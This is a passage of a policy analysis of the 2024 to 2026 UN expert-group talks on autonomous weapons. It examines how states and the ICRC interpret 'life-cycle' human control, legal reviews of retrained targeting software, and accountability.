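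UNIDIR is addressing the design stage through industry. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute is preparing voluntary guidelines for companies, and that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, are funding its new centre on AI. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, argued that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and predictable. Those companies also hold much of the evidence needed for assurance. Only states can endorse the 2023 declaration, and it leaves each government to obtain that evidence from the companies.

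## What the life-cycle wording commits states to: the dispute

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons and governments that oppose one have both accepted life-cycle language, but they draw different conclusions from it. Opponents can use it to argue that the way armed forces already develop, buy and use weapons makes new rules unnecessary. Delegations usually put forward only parts of this argument. In full, it has four steps:

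1. Decisions at every stage of a weapon's life shape what the weapon does.
2. People therefore exercise control over the weapon at every stage.
3. Enough control across the stages satisfies the law on attacks.
4. National practice under existing law is therefore sufficient.

Australia's 2019 account of its system of control comes close to making the whole argument.

### Where agreement ends

Hardly anyone disputes that early decisions shape a weapon's behaviour. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which calls for a binding treaty, describes life-cycle requirements on testing and reliability as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". According to a United Nations transcript, INHR, which brings together experts from leading states in military AI, similarly told the expert group on 31 August 2026 that principles of judgement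 and control mean something only if people can apply them in design, procurement, testing, training, deployment, monitoring and the study of incidents.

Shaping a weapon is less obviously a way of controlling it. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* describes control as "most critical" during use, and gives designers the task of making such control possible. On this view, an engineer who adds a radio link to the vehicle-hunting munition imagined earlier makes it possible to call off a strike, but only the operator with the radio can do so.

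Other supporters of a treaty do want human control at the early stages. Automated Decision Research, the research team of Stop Killer Robots, summarises what governments told the UN Secretary-General in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Costa Rica wanted meaningful human control "at all stages". Bulgaria wanted to preserve human control in research, validation, deployment and use, "but primarily at the targeting cycle". Both governments supported a new legal instrument, so a state can accept human control throughout a weapon's life and still want new law.

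The main disagreement is over the claim that enough control across the stages satisfies the law on attacks.

### Whether early control can govern a particular attack

The United Kingdom defended a version of that claim in the last week of the 2026 talks. The UK warned, according to a United Nations transcript, that focusing too narrowly on responsibility "at a single point in the lifecycle" would leave out other kinds of governance and control that help armed forces fight lawfully. It also described human control mechanisms as only one part of the controls that compliance may require.

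The International Committee of the Red Cross spoke next and agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. But it said people must control the weapon's *effects* "in the circumstances of a specific attack". The ICRC also shared New Zealand's concern that determining that an attack would be lawful is not enough, because people must carry that determination through into action.

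These positions are closer than they first appear. The UK also tied legal judgement to the attack, citing the treaty rule on precautions. It spreads only control, the measures that put this judgement into effect, across the life cycle. Canada told the same meeting that control could be direct or indirect and that people could act before or during an attack. Neither government claimed that a good test result could replace a judgement about conditions at the time of the attack.

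Suppose a commander launches the munition at two o'clock with a one-hour limit, and a school bus would normally use the road at twenty to three. If the army has closed the road to civilians, the limits on place and time control the effects of this attack, even if nobody can recall the munition. If the commander relies only on earlier trials in which the software rarely confused buses with armoured carriers, the commander has an error rate for roads in general but does not know whether a bus is coming. The objection therefore holds only against early control that nobody connects to the particular attack.

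Whether a judgement made in advance remains sound depends partly on how long the weapon operates. Singapore objected to a proposal that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a human to intervene meaningfully. That is a good reason not to require constant supervision of every system, but it applies less to a munition that circles for an hour.

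On the first day of the session, Brazil raised the concern that a loitering munition might search for hours or even days while the circumstances its users had considered changed. It therefore proposed that a weapon should fall outside the characterisation only if people had chosen the time and circumstances of the engagement as well as the specific target. Switzerland supported the proposal.

Early control also depends on what testers can find out. In its March statement on Box IV, Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can indicate behavior only for simpler, deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. If the campaign is right, testers will learn the least about complex systems, even though those systems most need testing.

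Some governments replied by asking for better tests. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine said on 2 September that it wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic", because realistic simulations create confidence in a system and inform human judgement. But the UK wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough.

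### Whether anyone answers for a shared decision

A second objection, which Richard Moyes raised about the guiding principles in 2019, is that responsibility spread over many people may rest with none of them. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. Article 36 also argues, on grounds of fairness, that users should be able to answer meaningfully for the effects of the systems they deploy.

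The six-state joint principles of 2022 keep responsibility with the command that uses a weapon, however many people shaped it. Under paragraph 17, states would develop weapons so that this command remains responsible for attacks that rely on autonomous functions. Paragraph 24 restates the rule that a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces. A country whose farmers died in an unlawful strike could therefore hold the attacking state responsible without first finding the engineer at fault.

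This is a good reply to the fear of a legal vacuum, but it does less to help a commander who inherits someone else's mistake. To separate the commander's error from the data team's, investigators would need records of who selected the training images, who approved them and which version of the software was in use. Shared responsibility therefore requires traceability. The UK told the group that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic of its decisions.

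The UK suggested mentioning only explainability, which it considered closely related to traceability. It did not object to keeping traceability if the text tied it to explainability. But explainability does not guarantee traceability. An explanation of why the software chose a tractor may show that it responded to the shape of the exhaust pipe without revealing who accepted the misleading pictures.

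Ukraine considered extending individual accountability to the development and acquisition of weapons, but thought the paragraph on legal reviews already covered the relevant obligations. A legal review does not, however, determine who is accountable for careless work that passed it.

### Recommendations that a state can decline

Under the first rolling text, of July 2024, states "must" ensure appropriate control and human judgement across the life cycle. By December 2025 the clause in the GGE on LAWS draft had weakened to "should" and "as applicable", which left governments free to do little.

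States objected to similar qualifiers in the final session. Bangladesh said that "include inter alia", "can limit" and "taking into account" might make essential safeguards optional. Peru wanted to delete "as appropriate" from the paragraph on legal reviews so that nobody could read the paragraph as weakening existing duties.

The best defence of flexible wording is that weapons and circumstances differ. A munition that destroys itself after ten minutes over an empty range, for example, may not need a radio link as well. Canada wanted the measures on control to depend on context, and did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 4*, the United States had defended the joint principles in 2022 as a practical way to move past abstract debates about terminology and towards measures that could gain consensus.

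The ICRC answered the point about context by noting that the measures were already general. They set no maximum area or flight time, and some required only that a user be able to limit or deactivate the weapon. The ICRC therefore considered all the measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case. This is the stronger position, since a state can adapt a general duty to its circumstances but must still meet it.

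Several supporters of a treaty would keep the life-cycle measures and make them binding. Stop Killer Robots wanted the measures in Box IV to become the basis for legal rules. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* proposed rewriting the box around one result, that development should produce systems that users adequately understand, along with their potential effects in the context of use. A ministry would then have to show that the munition's operators knew when it confuses tractors with tanks, and a certificate of testing would not be enough.

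In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the specific components of control and judgement, but was willing to leave other improvements to treaty negotiations. Switzerland told the preparatory committee that it still wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political elements. Such a combination could make some life-cycle measures legally binding and leave more technical ones, such as test methods, as good practice.

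### Whether existing law is enough

A state might exercise enough control over its own weapons and still benefit from rules that oblige others to do the same, so the last step of the argument needs separate support. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, Australia relied on there being no "express IHL requirement" for human control over a weapon. Canada found it unclear what gaps a new instrument would fill.

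Australia's point is hard to reconcile with the claim that control across the stages satisfies the law. If the law does not demand human control, a layered system of control is only one way to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. But Brazil found an implicit requirement for meaningful human control in the same body of law. This disagreement is a reason to clarify the rules. Austria made this case in September 2026 when it warned the preparatory committee against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to a United Nations transcript.

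The ICRC's August paper offers an answer to Canada's question about gaps. It recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and repeats the organisation's earlier call to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Trials can show that a munition recognises buses reliably, but not whether a particular bus will be carrying soldiers when the munition is used. Better control at the early stages would solve this problem only if the designers excluded buses from the target profile, as the ICRC's restriction would require.

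The ICRC told the March session that the text should also set out "additional specific measures", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the Convention among the more than 70 states ready to negotiate on that text despite its weak verbs.

### How Türkiye and Russia read the 2026 text

Shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September, Türkiye put its interpretation on record. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the references to control and human judgement to "not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It also did not read them as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon's operation "at every phase of its use".

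Türkiye's statement about constant control is less controversial than it may sound. The ICRC had already accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control, and Israel had told the group that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Türkiye was also referring to phases of *use*, so its statement does not deny that people should exercise some control during design or testing.

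Türkiye's view that the text sets no new standard matters more. Even here the ICRC partly agreed, since it derived control over effects from existing rules, but it thinks those rules require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what a weapon does in each attack. Türkiye did not commit itself to such a detailed reading. It added that by accepting the text it was not acknowledging that the provisions reflect settled customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

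Türkiye also protected the early stages of the life cycle from outside scrutiny. It interprets the report as neither affecting legitimate research, development and industrial activity nor requiring states to share source code or training data. Under that interpretation, Türkiye could tell another government that its engineers had tested a munition thoroughly, and that government would have no means of checking. Türkiye's statement does not bind the other parties to its interpretation, but it makes it difficult for them to claim later that Türkiye accepted more.

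Russia reached a similar result more directly the following week, when it told the preparatory committee that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide". It also saw large advantages in autonomous weapons and thought they could reduce harm.

Canada appeals to context, so outsiders can question whether a one-hour flight was suitable for a road beside a village. Under Russia's position, they have no agreed standard to apply. A state could choose control by design alone, and other governments could object only to the outcome, not to that choice.

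India and the United States suggested that states exchange information about their practice, which would limit this discretion slightly. India wanted the group to discuss how states implement the agreed elements and the guiding principles. The United States described voluntary exchanges on compliance as a confidence-building measure. Such exchanges might show that one army tests every software update while another does not, but they would not oblige the second army to test every update.

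### New software in the middle of a war

Suppose the army that owns the munition is at war, and its enemy starts hiding lorries under camouflage netting. The manufacturer retrains the target-recognition software on new pictures and delivers it within days. The new version finds the netted lorries, but it mistakes farm trailers under tarpaulins for lorries more often than the old one did. The warhead, range and orders have not changed. The brigade wants to install the software at once.

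Existing law still governs every attack. But even in a state that is party to Additional Protocol I, lawyers may disagree about whether retrained software makes the munition a *new* weapon that they must review.

| Text | What the update calls for | Who has to act | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint principles, 2022 | Legal review if the weapon's use changes significantly; testing and training as good practices | States, though most practices name no actor | A proposal that the group never adopted |
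| Rolling text, December 2025 | Review if the change significantly affects targeting functions or expected effects; testing, instructions and training | States; commanders and operators must also respect the limits on use | A draft, mostly "should" |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Testing and assurance; checks on safety features if the system updates continuously | Endorsing states, including their senior officials | A political commitment |

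Under the joint principles, the army could avoid a new legal review, because the munition would still target lorries on roads. The paragraph on risks to civilians is harder to avoid, because retraining is a form of development, so somebody would at least have to consider the trailers. A ministry might decide that certification was not feasible within a few days in wartime.

The rolling text fits the case best because the update changes how the munition identifies targets. Under it, the state should have a significant change reviewed, test the new version, and ensure that commanders and operators understand its limitations, including the problem with trailers. The measure against systems changing their own mission parameters would not apply, because engineers made this change before the mission.

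The draft is stricter about the attack itself. Box III prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires in the circumstances. A commander who knew only the old error rate might be unable to anticipate what the new software would do near a farm. The prohibition gives the commander a strong reason to demand the test results before launch, even though the testing clause is only a recommendation.

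The political declaration's clause on testing and assurance across the entire life cycle applies to the update. If the approved use covered only lorries in plain view, officials would have to define the new use before testing the munition for it. If the manufacturer sends updates regularly, the endorsing state should also check that critical safety features still work, though a ministry might not count the confusion over trailers as a safety matter. The declaration mentions legal reviews as a step towards lawful use but doesn't specify when an update needs one.

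None of the three texts gives the manufacturer a duty of its own. The state would have to obtain the new error rate through its contract or domestic law, and a state that had bought the munition abroad might have little leverage during a war. The texts also don't set an acceptable error rate or a deadline for a review.

The wording on modified weapons remained in dispute until the end of the 2026 talks. Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove the word "significant" so that a state could not dismiss a change as minor. The UK preferred a "material" impact, a standard it considered more familiar to legal reviewers. Ukraine rejected suggestions to merge the clause with the one on new weapons because it saw the review of modifications as a separate safeguard against misuse.

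The group did not settle the matter. France told the preparatory committee that the final report lacked, among other things, legal reviews of modified systems, the technical characteristics of tests, and the practical side of accountability. The United States listed when and how to review modifications among the questions that needed more time.
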